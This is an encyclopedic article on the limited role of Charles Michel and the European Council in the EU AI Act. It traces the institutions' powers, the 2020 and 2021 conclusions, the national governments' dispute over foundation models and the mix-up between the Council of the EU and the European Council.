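# Charles Michel and the European Council's role in the EU AI Act

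## The European Council, the Council of the EU and the Commission

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is a European Union law that sets duties for the makers and users of AI systems according to the level of risk. It bans a few practices, such as some forms of rating people on their social behaviour. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, must meet strict requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. The Act also requires disclosure for chatbots and AI-generated images, and a separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models. The legal scholar Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, calls the Act essentially product safety legislation, because it treats AI systems as products that makers must render safe before selling them. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its rules have applied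 since 2 August 2026, though an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Charles Michel, a liberal politician from French-speaking Belgium, was the country's prime minister from October 2014 to October 2019 and President of the European Council from 1 December 2019 to 30 November 2024.

The European Commission proposed the Act in the second year of Michel's presidency, and the law entered into force four months before he left office. The European Council has no power to pass laws, though several outlets credited it with passing the Act. Any influence it had came through the written conclusions of its meetings, national leaders' instructions to their own ministers and diplomats, and Michel's public statements.

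### What each institution may do

The European Council brings together the heads of state or government of the member states, its own President and the President of the Commission. Under Article 15 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (2020), it gives the Union "the necessary impetus for its development" and defines its general political directions and priorities, but it "shall not exercise legislative functions." It holds regular meetings twice every six months. The leaders decide by consensus unless the treaties provide otherwise, so a text passes when no leader objects. The exceptions mostly concern appointments. The leaders use qualified majority voting to elect their President and to propose a candidate for President of the Commission.

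The Council of the EU, which the treaty calls simply "the Council", is separate from the European Council. Under Article 16, it makes laws and sets the budget jointly with the European Parliament. Each member state sends one minister, who can commit the government and cast its vote. Which minister attends depends on the subject, and telecommunications ministers handled the AI Act. A law passes by qualified majority, which requires at least 55% of the member states (and no fewer than fifteen) representing at least 65% of the EU's population. At least four states must oppose a law to block it. The member states take turns chairing meetings for six months each, except meetings of foreign ministers, which the EU's foreign policy chief chairs. A committee of the states' ambassadors, Coreper, prepares the decisions.

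Under Article 17, with few exceptions, Parliament and the Council can pass a law only on the basis of a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The commissioners serve for five years under a President who sets their guidelines and chairs their meetings. They act as a single body and, under the companion Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), decide by a majority of all commissioners. Article 17 also requires them to be independent, and they may neither "seek nor take instructions" from any government or other institution.

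That last rule limits what the European Council can do with its conclusions. When the leaders invite the Commission to propose something, it has no legal duty to comply. It has political reasons to do so, since the leaders choose the candidate for its presidency and the Commission President is in the room while they agree the text. The leaders have more direct influence over the Council of the EU. In most member states, the prime minister sits in the European Council and heads the government whose minister votes on the law, so the same government can take part in both setting general direction and making law.

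### The President's powers

Michel was prime minister of Belgium before he became President of the European Council in 2019. As prime minister, he represented Belgium in the European Council and led the government whose ministers voted in the Council of the EU. He gave up both roles when he became President, because Article 15 of the TEU bars the President from holding national office. He also had no vote in the European Council, because Article 235 of the TFEU excludes its President and the President of the Commission from voting.

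That left Michel with managing the meetings. The President convenes the leaders and chairs their meetings, and the treaty requires him to "drive forward" their work. He prepares the meetings with the President of the Commission, drawing on work by the General Affairs Council, the ministers who coordinate EU business. He must try to bring the leaders to consensus, and he reports to the European Parliament after each meeting. He also represents the EU abroad "at his level", meaning towards other heads of state or government, but only on foreign and security policy. This last power gave Michel no part in the AI Act, which is a law on the EU's internal market.

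Of the President's powers, the drafting of conclusions came closest to the Act. *European Council meeting (21 and 22 October 2021)* (2021), a Council of the EU cover note of 11 October 2021, went to the member states' ambassadors ten days before the leaders met, with draft conclusions attached. The President had prepared the draft "in close cooperation" with the leader of Slovenia, which then held the rotating presidency, and the President of the Commission, as the European Council's Rules of Procedure require. The draft covered six subjects, from COVID-19 to external relations, and a regulatory framework for AI was one of five bullet points under the digital heading.

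Drafting the European Council's conclusions gave Michel some influence because the body works by consensus. A sentence already in the draft stays unless somebody asks to change it, and a missing subject is added only if somebody proposes it. But Michel shared the drafting with the president of the Commission, which had written the AI proposal, and all 27 governments had time to object before the meeting began. The leaders then adopted the final text collectively. A line on AI in the conclusions is therefore good evidence of what all the leaders could accept, but much weaker evidence of what Michel wanted.

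### Who acted at each step

The AI Act went through the ordinary legislative procedure, in which the European Parliament and the Council of the EU must both approve the same text.

Only the Commission could start the legislative procedure for the AI Act, and it did so on 21 April 2021, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The European Council had discussed AI in October 2020 and invited the Commission to define high-risk systems, but that invitation was a political request and was not part of the procedure.

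Parliament and the Council could then each amend the proposal separately. In the Council, national officials and ambassadors worked through the text under successive rotating presidencies. According to European Sources Online, ministers agreed their general approach, the Council's opening position, on 6 December 2022, and Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023.

Parliament and the Council then negotiated a common text in trilogues, with the Commission assisting both sides. Two members of Parliament, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, led its team. The country holding the rotating presidency, Spain in the last months, negotiated for the Council. They reached a provisional agreement on 9 December 2023 after three days of talks. Some national leaders pressed their governments' views on the Spanish negotiators, but they had to do so through the Council because the European Council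 does not take part in trilogues.

Parliament and the Council then both had to adopt the agreed text. Parliament voted first, on 13 March 2024, and passed it by 523 votes to 46 with 49 abstentions, as Open Future's *European Parliament approves final AI Act text* reported. The Council approved Parliament's version on 21 May. Under Article 294(4) of the TFEU, the Council's approval adopts the act in the wording Parliament has passed, so the ministers could not change a clause without prolonging the procedure.

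The last step in adopting the AI Act was signature. The signatories cannot alter such a law, but a footnote in the Council of the EU's *Monthly Summary of Council Acts* (2024) explains that it counts as adopted only after the presidents and secretaries-general of both Parliament and the Council have signed it. The AI Act is therefore dated 13 June 2024 rather than 21 May. It appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, on 12 July.

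The President of the European Council has no task at any of these steps. In a few areas, including some matters of criminal law and social security for people who work in another member state, a government can halt a draft law and refer it to the European Council. The AI Act rests on Articles 16 and 114 of the TFEU, which concern data protection and the internal market, and neither article allows this. A leader who disliked the Act had to assemble a blocking minority with other governments in the Council.

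### The vote of 21 May 2024 and the two Michels

Much of the reporting on the final vote named the wrong institution. The news site Brussels Signal (2024) began its article by saying that the European Council had "unanimously" approved the Act. The headlines of Digital Watch's *European Council gives final approval to EU AI Act* and the law firm Faegre Drinker's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) contain the same mistake.

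The Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2024) places the vote at the Council's 4024th meeting, in its transport, telecommunications and energy formation. Brussels Signal's article included evidence against its own opening line, a post in which Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, announced that he was meeting "EU Digital Ministers" in Brussels.

Breton also wrote that the 27 member states had adopted the Act unanimously, and the record supports him on this point. The Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2024) name no country as opposing the AI Act or abstaining, whereas they name Hungary as voting against three energy laws on the same list. Ministers approved the Act without debate because it was an "A" item, meaning that the ambassadors had already settled it, on 15 May.

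Member states backed the law unanimously, but not all were content with it. Austria attached a long statement objecting, among other things, that the exceptions allowing police to use real-time facial recognition and similar techniques in public places went too far. France welcomed the law and asked for flexible implementation that would favour innovation. Both governments recorded their views in the Council of the EU, where they had a vote on the law.

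Ministers in the Council of the EU, as a formality, approved a text that their ambassadors had already cleared. Under the voting rule, fifteen member states with a large enough combined population could have carried it against the other twelve. Confusing the Council of the EU with the European Council gives the false impression that presidents and prime ministers decided the matter, each with a veto and with Charles Michel in the chair.

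The error is easy to make, however, because the two bodies have similar names and share a secretariat, a building and a website. When the transport association ERTICO republished the Council's press release on the vote, it gave the source as "European Council | Council of the European Union", the shared website's label. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation outside the EU, also has a similar name. It was completing its own AI convention that spring, and the Commission briefed the ministers on the convention at the same meeting.

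A shared surname made the two institutions easier to confuse. Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU in the first half of 2024, and the press release on the Act's adoption, reproduced by the New Zealand site Scoop (2024), carried a statement by Mathieu Michel, Belgium's secretary of state for digitisation. He is Charles Michel's younger brother and belongs to the same party. IEU Monitoring (2024) also quoted Petra De Sutter, the deputy prime minister and telecommunications minister, who called the adoption historic, but the announcement carried Mathieu Michel's name. The release also said that the presidents of the European Parliament and "of the Council" would now sign the law. Readers who knew of a President Michel in Brussels could easily have assumed that he was the Council president it mentioned.

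At first sight, the signature seems to support that reading. In the Official Journal text, which Smuha's note reprints, the Act ends with two signatures: "R. METSOLA" for the European Parliament and "M. MICHEL" for the Council, each under the title "The President".

The second signatory of the AI Act was almost certainly Mathieu Michel, not his brother Charles. The Journal does not print first names, and a French speaker might read the "M." as *Monsieur*, but it is plainly an initial, like the "R." for Roberta Metsola beside it. Charles Michel signed as "C. MICHEL", "For the European Council", on the decision electing his successor, António Costa, two weeks later (European Council, 2024). In a law's closing lines, "The President" of the Council is a representative of the country holding the rotating presidency, which was then Belgium, and Charles Michel could not hold a post in the Belgian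 government.

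## What the European Council's conclusions asked for

The leaders can use their conclusions to invite the Commission to propose a law, urge Parliament and the Council of the EU to finish one, or declare a subject a priority. The conclusions don't change the law, but officials follow them up. For instance, the *Follow-up Note to the European Council Meeting of 19-20 October 2017* (2017) went through the conclusions paragraph by paragraph and listed the next steps, who had to take them and by when. Officials then tracked progress in a separate document before each later meeting.

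### 2017 and 2018, before Michel's presidency

The European Council first asked for urgency on AI on 19 October 2017, when Donald Tusk was its President and Michel attended as prime minister of Belgium. The European Council (2017) listed nine things that a "Digital Europe" needed, from fast networks to fair taxation. One was "a sense of urgency to address emerging trends" such as AI and blockchain. The leaders also wanted a high level of data protection, digital rights and ethical standards, and they invited the Commission to put forward a European approach to AI by early 2018.

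Officials took this as a call for a law. According to the *Follow-up Note*, they expected the Commission to consult the public, assess the likely impact and present "a legislative proposal" on AI and blockchain by early 2018. Instead, on 25 April 2018, the Commission published *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, a policy paper without legal force. The Commission proposed the AI Act three years later.

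The Commission came up with the idea of a coordinated plan on AI and offered to draw one up in its April 2018 paper. When the leaders returned to AI on 28 June, they invited the Commission to work on the plan with member states, as the Council of the European Union (2019) later recalled. The European Commission's press release *Member States and Commission to work together to boost artificial intelligence* describes the leaders as having endorsed the offer. An "invitation" in the conclusions can therefore mean that the leaders approve of something the Commission already intends to do. That possibility matters for their best-known request on AI, made in October 2020.

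### The three requests of October 2020

Ten months into Michel's presidency, AI got a numbered paragraph of its own. In paragraph 13 of its conclusions of 1 and 2 October, the European Council (2020) declared that the EU needed to be a global leader in developing "secure, trustworthy and ethical" AI. It then invited the Commission to do three things:

- propose ways to increase public and private investment, at European and national level, in AI research, innovation and deployment;
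- ensure better coordination between European research centres, with more networks and synergies "based on excellence";
- "provide a clear, objective definition of high-risk Artificial Intelligence systems".

The leaders did not explicitly ask for a law on AI, and the AI paragraph sets no deadline and names no legal instrument. By contrast, elsewhere in the same conclusions they looked forward to the Commission's proposal for a Digital Services Act by the end of the year and called for an EU-wide framework for electronic identification, with a proposal by mid-2021. But the request for a definition of "high-risk" AI systems makes little sense unless the leaders expected a law, because the label matters only if some duty follows from it. They seem to have assumed that the Commission was preparing rules, and to have asked it to be precise about which systems the rules would cover.

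The AI paragraph was in the draft before the leaders met. The Council of the European Union's *Special meeting of the European Council (24 and 25 September 2020)* (2020), a note of 21 September named after the meeting's original dates, contains the whole paragraph. Governments had ten days to revise it, but the only change was the correction of a misspelt "trustworthy". Ministers discussed the draft on 22 September, according to the Council of the European Union (2020), and other passages did change before the leaders adopted the text. For example, the paragraph on industrial policy gained a reference to strategic stockpiling, and the one on electronic identification gained a reference to interoperable digital signatures.

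Michel prepared this draft with Germany, which then held the rotating presidency, and the Commission President, so the request for a definition need not have been his idea. An earlier draft had leaked on 9 September, and Agence Europe's *Digital, internal market and industry will be focus at upcoming European Council* reported that member states had been invited to respond to it. The article mentioned AI only as one of the technologies to be funded, but its summary was short, so the draft may already have contained the request. If it did not, a government could have suggested the request in the following twelve days. Such exchanges were routine. The Council of the European Union's *European Council meeting (10 and 11 December 2020)* (2020) shows that, before that meeting, the secretariat circulated the elements Michel intended to include and asked governments to respond a week before the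 draft itself was due. The Commission could also have helped draft the invitation, which was addressed to it.

The European Council (2024) published the minutes four years after the meeting. They record only that the leaders "provided guidance" on the single market, industrial policy and digital policy, and they do not mention AI.

### Did the leaders shape the high-risk approach?

Most of the AI Act's duties concern high-risk systems, so the European Council's request for a definition of these systems is its most likely contribution to the law's design. Crediting the leaders with the high-risk approach requires showing that they asked for it, that the Commission had not already chosen it, that the Commission acted because they asked, and that the result survived in the final law.

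The leaders asked for a definition of high-risk AI. They did not ask the Commission to base a law on that category, and by October 2020 they did not need to.

The Commission had set out its risk-based approach more than seven months earlier, on 19 February 2020, in a consultation document called the *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*. The German think tank cep, in a policy brief also called *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, summarised the central proposal as binding requirements for high-risk applications and voluntary ones for the rest. It approved of the approach but found the definition of "high-risk" too imprecise to give companies legal certainty. The leaders' request for a "clear, objective definition" reads like a response to the same weakness.

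The rest of paragraph 13 also follows the White Paper closely. The Commission had divided its plans into an "ecosystem of excellence", which covered research, investment and cooperation between member states, and an "ecosystem of trust", which covered the rules. The leaders' requests on investment and research centres belong to the first, and their request for a definition to the second.

The evidence that the Commission acted on the leaders' request comes mainly from the Commission itself. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), which accompanied the proposed Act, says the proposal responded to "explicit requests" from Parliament and the European Council. It quotes the "sense of urgency" of 2017 and cites the 2020 call for clarity about which applications counted as high-risk. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) goes further, describing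 the legal framework as "entrusted by the European Council", and says the framework will define a high-risk AI system.

These citations prove that the Commission knew of the request and found it useful, but they are weaker evidence that the request changed anything. The Commission was about to send the proposal to ministers from the same governments, so it had an obvious interest in presenting it as something their leaders wanted. It also overstated the leaders' request when it wrote in the memorandum that Parliament and the European Council had "repeatedly expressed calls for legislative action" on AI. This is a fair description of Parliament's position, since it adopted a resolution containing the text of a draft regulation in October 2020. The leaders, however, had asked for a European approach in 2017 and for a definition in 2020. The memorandum first traces the proposal to Commission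 President Ursula von der Leyen's promise of AI legislation in her political guidelines for 2019–2024, and then to the White Paper.

In the memorandum, the Commission follows the sentence on high-risk applications by citing "the most recent Conclusions from 21 October 2020", which called for action on the opacity, complexity and bias of some AI systems. Germany issued these conclusions as chair of the Council of the EU, under the title *Presidency conclusions* (Council of the European Union, 2020), and they concern the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They come much closer to the substance of the Act than anything in paragraph 13, so readers who mistake them for European Council conclusions could give the leaders too much credit.

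A change in the Commission's plans that same month is a better way to judge the leaders' influence. The White Paper would generally have treated an application as high-risk only if both its sector and its use were risky. Software for booking hospital appointments would probably not have counted as high-risk, because health care is a sensitive sector but booking an appointment is not a dangerous use. On 27 October 2020, Margrethe Vestager, the Commission vice-president responsible for digital policy, told two European Parliament committees that the Commission intended to drop the sector criterion and consider only the use, Agence Europe reported in *Artificial intelligence, Commission is abandoning idea of cumulative criteria to identify high-risk* (2020).

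The leaders' request may have prompted the change, since Vestager spoke less than four weeks after they had asked for a clear definition, and a single criterion is simpler than two. But she was confirming an intention, so the decision may well have been made before the request. The more than 1,250 comments the Commission had received on the White Paper, or the resolutions on AI that Parliament had adopted a week before she spoke, could also have prompted it.

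National governments pressed the same point in October 2020, when Denmark's industry minister, Simon Kollerup, and representatives of thirteen other member states signed a position paper, *Innovative and Trustworthy AI* (2020). They welcomed the Commission's plan for a European framework and asked for "clear definitions" of AI and of serious risk. They wanted an "objective methodology" that would weigh the possible harm and its probability, and they wanted high-risk AI to be "the exception rather than the rule". They thought a test based only on sector and application would put too much AI in the high-risk category. They also argued for voluntary labels and other soft law to supplement existing legislation.

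The words "clear" and "objective" appear in both this paper and the leaders' request, and the two texts probably have a common background. The Belgian signatory, Philippe De Backer, left office on 1 October 2020, when a new government took over, so the ministers may have settled their text before the leaders met. This does not show that the request came from the fourteen governments. Germany, which helped Michel prepare the draft conclusions, did not sign the paper. Xavier Bettel of Luxembourg, who signed as both prime minister and minister for communication and media, was the only signatory who sat in the European Council. Luxembourg had a statement about the single market and 5G added to the minutes of the October meeting, but the statement did not mention AI.

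The Commission did not clearly give the fourteen what they wanted either. They objected that the double test would catch too many systems, and the Commission responded to the debate by removing one of the test's two conditions, which, other things being equal, lets more systems qualify. The leaders' request for a clear and objective definition did not address this dispute, since such a definition can be broad or narrow.

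The strongest argument that the European Council mattered is that its wording ruled out some alternatives. The Commission's impact assessment compared several kinds of law, from a voluntary labelling scheme to mandatory requirements for all AI, whatever the risk. Neither of these needs a high-risk category. By asking for a definition of high-risk AI, all 27 leaders signalled that they could accept a law with such a category, which made it politically safer for the Commission to propose one. This was real political support, though the Commission had already published the plan.

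The final law kept the high-risk approach and refers to the conclusions. A footnote to its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose, cites page 6 of the October 2020 text, where paragraph 13 appears. The citation supports the aim of making the EU a global leader in secure, trustworthy and ethical AI, and does not attribute the definition of high-risk systems to the leaders. The second of the four conditions for crediting them with the approach is not met, because the Commission had chosen it before they asked. They may have pushed the Commission towards a more precise definition, but Parliament, several governments and outside critics were also pushing for one.

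### "Innovation-friendly": the change of October 2021

By October 2021, the Commission's proposal had been with Parliament and the Council of the EU for six months. The draft conclusions that the Council of the EU's secretariat circulated on 11 October stressed the importance of rapid progress on "establishing a regulatory framework for artificial intelligence". In the text the leaders adopted, which the secretariat issued on 22 October, this had become "an innovation-friendly regulatory framework". The rest of the sentence hardly changed. In both versions, the framework was meant to speed up the uptake of AI by companies and public bodies while ensuring safety and full respect for fundamental rights.

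The new adjective shows that at least one participant wanted to stress innovation and that no leader objected strongly enough to keep it out. In the same list, the draft had called for a comprehensive regulatory framework for data, and the leaders adopted a version that described this framework too as "conducive to innovation", so somebody was apparently adjusting the tone of the whole digital chapter.

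The comparison cannot identify that person or government. Ambassadors, ministers, Michel's staff and the leaders themselves all handled the text between the two versions. The fourteen governments of the 2020 position paper are plausible candidates, since they had called for an "innovation-friendly single market for AI", but the phrase is too common in EU documents to identify the source. If anything, the change is evidence against Michel as the source, because the version he had prepared did not contain the adjective. He may still have proposed it later, or accepted it to secure agreement.

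The new wording also had no clear effect on the law. The leaders did not say which duties should be lighter or which companies should benefit. The Commission's proposal already contained measures to support innovation, such as regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test AI systems under a regulator's supervision, so the presence of these measures in the final Act cannot be traced to the new wording.

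The leaders pressed less strongly for speed on AI than on other digital laws. They wanted agreement by the end of the year on the Roaming Regulation, which limits charges for using a mobile phone abroad. They asked for an ambitious agreement on the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act "as soon as possible". AI came after these, in a list of "other existing and future initiatives" that needed rapid progress. Ministers agreed their general approach to the AI Act more than thirteen months later.

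### No mention in October or December 2023

EU leaders met on 26 and 27 October 2023, six weeks before negotiators reached the political deal on the AI Act. In its conclusions, the European Council (2023) urged Parliament and the Council of the EU to agree promptly on three laws: the Critical Raw Materials Act, the Net-Zero Industry Act and a reform of the electricity market. The conclusions also call for a stronger competitive position in digital technologies and less regulatory burden, but do not mention AI or the AI Act.

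The next regular meeting began on 14 December, five days after the deal. Its conclusions, in the European Council's *Réunion du Conseil européen (14 et 15 décembre 2023)* (2023), do not mention AI either. The leaders had urgent business, including the decision to open accession talks with Ukraine and Moldova and a dispute over the EU budget. But they also welcomed the outcome of the COP28 climate conference and an agreement on another EU law, a directive on criminal penalties for breaking sanctions.

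The European Council gave the negotiators no written guidance on the AI Act at either the October or the December meeting. By December there was little need for it, because the negotiators had finished the main work and the deal needed no push from the leaders. The October omission is more significant, because the negotiations were still open and the leaders were naming laws that they wanted finished. They may have thought that the AI Act was progressing well without their help, or some governments may have preferred to keep a contested law out of a text that needed everyone's consent.

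## How national leaders influenced the text

A president or prime minister who wanted to change the AI Act could try to have the European Council request the change in its conclusions, or could instruct their government's minister and ambassador in the Council of the EU. Governments worked through the Council of the EU from 2021 to 2024 and changed the Act considerably. There is no sign that any of them took a dispute over the Act to the European Council.

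The leaders' personal role in this is harder to establish, because ambassadors speak for their governments and their instructions may come from a prime minister, a minister or a civil servant. France's president was the only leader to argue publicly about the Act's most disputed rules while negotiators were still settling them.

### The ministers' position, 2021 and 2022

Telecommunications ministers held their first in-depth debate on the Act by video conference on 14 October 2021. According to the Council of the EU's *Informal video conference of telecommunications ministers, 14 October 2021* (2021), they supported a single law for all sectors, welcomed the risk-based approach and wanted the law to foster innovation, but they also wanted more discussion of its scope, definitions and rules for the police.

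A week later, the leaders called for an "innovation-friendly" framework, a term they may have taken from the ministers. If so, the leaders were repeating their ministers' view rather than giving them direction.

The ministers agreed their general approach on 6 December 2022. The Council of the EU (2022) listed the main changes to the Commission's proposal. Ministers narrowed the definition of AI to keep out simpler software, extended the ban on social scoring to private companies, and explicitly excluded national security, defence and military uses. They also required general-purpose AI systems to meet some of the rules for high-risk systems, once a later implementing act had specified how.

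Another change affected the high-risk category. This was the only part of the Act on which the leaders had made a specific request, asking in 2020 for an "objective" definition. Ministers added a filter that exempted systems on the high-risk list from the strict duties if they were unlikely to cause serious harm. The final Act contains a version of this filter and lets companies judge whether their own systems qualify. According to *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025), the European Parliament's legal service objected that this left "a high level of subjectivity" to companies.

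Maggiore and colleagues, writing for the journalism group Investigate Europe, analysed more than 100 documents from the ambassadors' meetings. These documents are the best evidence that governments changed the law through their instructions. On 18 November 2022, France's representative told the other ambassadors that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria later supported the French position. The final Act exempts AI used for national security, even when a private company operates it.

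Governments made similar demands about policing in the autumn of 2023. Spain's ambassador defended software that predicts who will commit a crime, Greece wanted prisons and border zones exempted from any ban, and France wanted to let the police search footage for people displaying a religious or political symbol if those people were involved in violent extremism. Critics of the Act see the resulting exceptions as loopholes for surveillance. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that the exceptions would have little practical effect, because national constitutions and other laws still protect fundamental rights.

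### The dispute over foundation models

The hardest dispute was over foundation models, large AI models that can be used for many tasks, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. The final Act calls them general-purpose AI models. Parliament wanted binding rules for their developers. Spain, which was negotiating for the Council of the EU, proposed a tiered system with stricter duties for the most powerful models.

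In November 2023, France and Germany rejected that approach, and Parliament's representatives reportedly walked out of a meeting early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that when he left the room, he would have put the Act's chance of passing at "maybe 0% or 10%" (*After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*).

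President Emmanuel Macron took up the argument on 17 November, saying in a video message to a start-up event in Paris that the law should regulate "the uses, rather than the technologies themselves", AFP (2023) reported. A day later, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper. They likewise argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI, not in the underlying technology, so the Act should leave foundation models to "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023).

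Under their plan, each developer would publish a model card, a document describing the model's capabilities and limits. A European body could draw up guidelines and check the cards. Developers would face no penalties at first, and later only for repeated breaches of the code, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

The three governments wanted to protect European start-ups that might compete with American companies. Sources told the Reuters reporter Foo that Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany had lobbied their governments. Parliament objected that exempting the most powerful models would leave the whole burden of the law on smaller companies, according to the Euractiv reporter Bertuzzi (2024). The objection was serious because a company that builds a recruitment tool on somebody else's model may be unable to test or correct that model.

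Macron's speech suggests that he personally supported the French position, though not that he drafted it or negotiated the paper. In Germany, digital minister Volker Wissing and Franziska Brantner, a state secretary in the economy ministry, defended the paper in public. Leaders may also have discussed it with each other, since AI was on the agenda for talks between the German and Italian governments in Berlin on 22 November. The European Council and its President had no role in those talks.

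The dispute then moved up through the Council of the EU. Officials were due to discuss it in the telecommunications working group on 21 November. Negotiators met Parliament's team on 27 November and made no progress, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The Spanish presidency put the dispute on the ambassadors' agenda for 1 December, five days before the last trilogue.

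### What the December deal contained

The final trilogue began on the afternoon of 6 December and ended shortly before midnight on 8 December, after more than 37 hours of talks. The negotiators settled the rules on foundation models in the first 22 hours, and Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed, Agence Europe reported.

The deal put binding duties on all developers of general-purpose models. They had to keep technical documentation up to date, comply with copyright law and publish summaries of their training data. Developers of models that posed a "systemic risk" also had to evaluate them, test them against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks they found, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity. The main test for systemic risk was whether a model's training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The deal kept the codes that France, Germany and Italy had wanted, but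 as a way for developers to comply with these duties rather than as a replacement for them.

The governments did better on security, which took up the last day. Parliament had wanted to ban the police from using real-time facial recognition in public places. The Council of the EU obtained exceptions for purposes such as preventing terrorist attacks and finding victims or suspects of listed serious crimes, subject to prior authorisation. France gained much of what it wanted on policing, where many other governments supported it, but lost most of what it wanted on foundation models, where most of the Council of the EU was prepared to accept binding rules.

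Macron criticised the deal on 11 December at an innovation event in Toulouse. He said the new rules were "not a good idea", according to Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework not a good idea, Macron says* (2023). He thought the EU risked regulating things it no longer produced or invented.

### Could France, Germany and Italy block the Act?

After the joint paper, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) predicted that binding rules on foundation models would not get a qualified majority in the Council of the EU. The population figures seem to support this, since opponents with more than 35% of the EU's population can normally block a law. In 2023, Germany had 18.59%, France 15.16% and Italy 13.32%, according to the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2022/2518* (2022). Together they had 47.07%.

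But three states cannot block a law, however large they are. Without a fourth opponent, the qualified majority "shall be deemed attained", as quoted in Lewik's *Qualified majority for acting in the Council of the European Union*. If only France, Germany and Italy had opposed the Act, the other 24 states could have adopted it despite representing less than the usual 65% of the EU's population. Any fourth state, even Malta with 0.12% of the population, would have been enough to block it.

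The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2023/2827* (2023) introduced new population figures, which applied by the time ambassadors met on 2 February 2024. They changed the three countries' combined share by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Austria, which had concerns about data protection and biometric identification, was a possible fourth opponent. Slovakia also had reservations but did not threaten to vote against the Act. The table shows what different groups could have done.

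| States voting against | Number of states | Share of EU population | Enough to block? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| France, Germany, Italy (2023) | 3 | 47.07% | No, one state short |
| France, Germany, Italy, Malta (2023) | 4 | 47.19% | Yes |
| France, Germany, Italy, Austria (2024) | 4 | 49.10% | Yes |
| France, Italy, Austria (2024) | 3 | 30.38% | No |
| France, Italy, Austria, Slovakia (2024) | 4 | 31.59% | No, too little population |

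Germany's decision mattered most. With Germany, the sceptics needed one more state of any size, but without it, France, Italy and Austria needed at least one more state and over 4.6% more of the EU's population. Poland alone could have supplied that, but most of the remaining states could not.

No single government had a veto over the Act in the Council of the EU, although PYMNTS's *EU Member Countries Unanimously Approve Groundbreaking Artificial Intelligence Act Amid Controversy* mentioned a possible "veto" by the dissenting countries. In the European Council, where the leaders decide by consensus, Macron alone could have kept a sentence praising the Act out of the conclusions, but he could not have used that power to change the Act. A sentence asking for lighter rules on foundation models would have needed every other leader's agreement, and Parliament could still have ignored it.

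### Why France held out until February 2024

Belgium took over the rotating presidency in January 2024 and presented the final text on 24 January. It refused to make significant changes, because Parliament might then have reopened the deal. Bertuzzi reported that member states could only accept or reject the text. France tried to delay the ambassadors' vote and to gather enough opponents to win concessions or reject the agreement.

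That attempt failed when Germany changed sides. On 30 January, Wissing announced that Germany would support the deal. According to Bertuzzi, his partners in the governing coalition had left him isolated. Italy decided against a confrontation because it had no leading AI start-up to defend and held the presidency of the G7, where AI was a major subject.

The French government was divided. The economy ministry criticised the deal, but the culture ministry wanted to protect copyright holders and the interior ministry was satisfied with the exceptions for the police. A president or prime minister would be the obvious person to settle this disagreement, but Bertuzzi does not say who did.

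France dropped its opposition just before the ambassadors met on 2 February, and they endorsed the text unanimously. Ambassadors give an "indicative vote" on laws rather than a formal one, which shows the presidency how their ministers intend to vote, as the Council of the EU's *How does the Council vote?* explains. Their unanimity made the ministers' approval in May almost certain.

By holding out, France obtained regular updates to the systemic risk threshold and a reference to business secrecy in a recital, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*. The French economy ministry said its position had become favourable "because we have been heard". These gains were small compared with what the November paper had sought. The negotiators had already fixed the Act's operative provisions, and a source told Agence Europe that there were few last-minute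 changes. France also set conditions for how the EU should apply the law, including protection for trade secrets and no excessive burden on companies, but the binding duties on developers stayed.

### No sign of mediation by Michel

There is no record that the leaders discussed the dispute at a European Council meeting or that Charles Michel mediated in it. They had a good opportunity when the European Council met on 14 and 15 December 2023, three days after Macron's speech in Toulouse. The ambassadors were due to examine the deal on 15 December. The leaders' conclusions from that meeting do not mention AI. The Council of the EU's timeline of the Act has only one entry for the European Council, its request of October 2020.

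Press coverage also suggests that neither the European Council nor Michel intervened in the dispute. Agence Europe and Euractiv followed it closely from November to February and described the parts played by ministers, ambassadors and the Spanish and Belgian presidencies. A discussion among all 27 leaders or an attempt by Michel to broker a compromise would have been an important part of that story.

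Leaders telephone each other and talk on the sidelines of summits, and Michel spoke to them regularly as part of his job, so one of them may well have raised the Act with him informally. But the known steps are enough to explain the outcome: Parliament insisted on binding rules, Germany withdrew its opposition, and France could no longer find enough allies.

### The amending law and the leaders after Michel

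António Costa succeeded Michel on 1 December 2024. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed a law to simplify the AI Act and postpone its duties for high-risk systems. The leaders had already called for simpler digital rules in their conclusions.

The earliest such call came in October 2024, in Michel's last months in office, when the European Council asked the EU institutions and member states to act on two reports about Europe's economy by former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi. In the Budapest declaration of 8 November 2024, the leaders called for a "simplification revolution", according to a press release republished by the New York business chamber EACCNY. The Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) describes the Commission's proposal as "a follow-up to the EU Leaders' call" of October 2024.

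This links the leaders under Michel only distantly to the later delay. Officials cited the leaders' general call for competitiveness, made thirteen months earlier, as background to a specific proposal on AI. In 2021, the Commission had similarly cited the leaders' earlier conclusions in support of the original Act.

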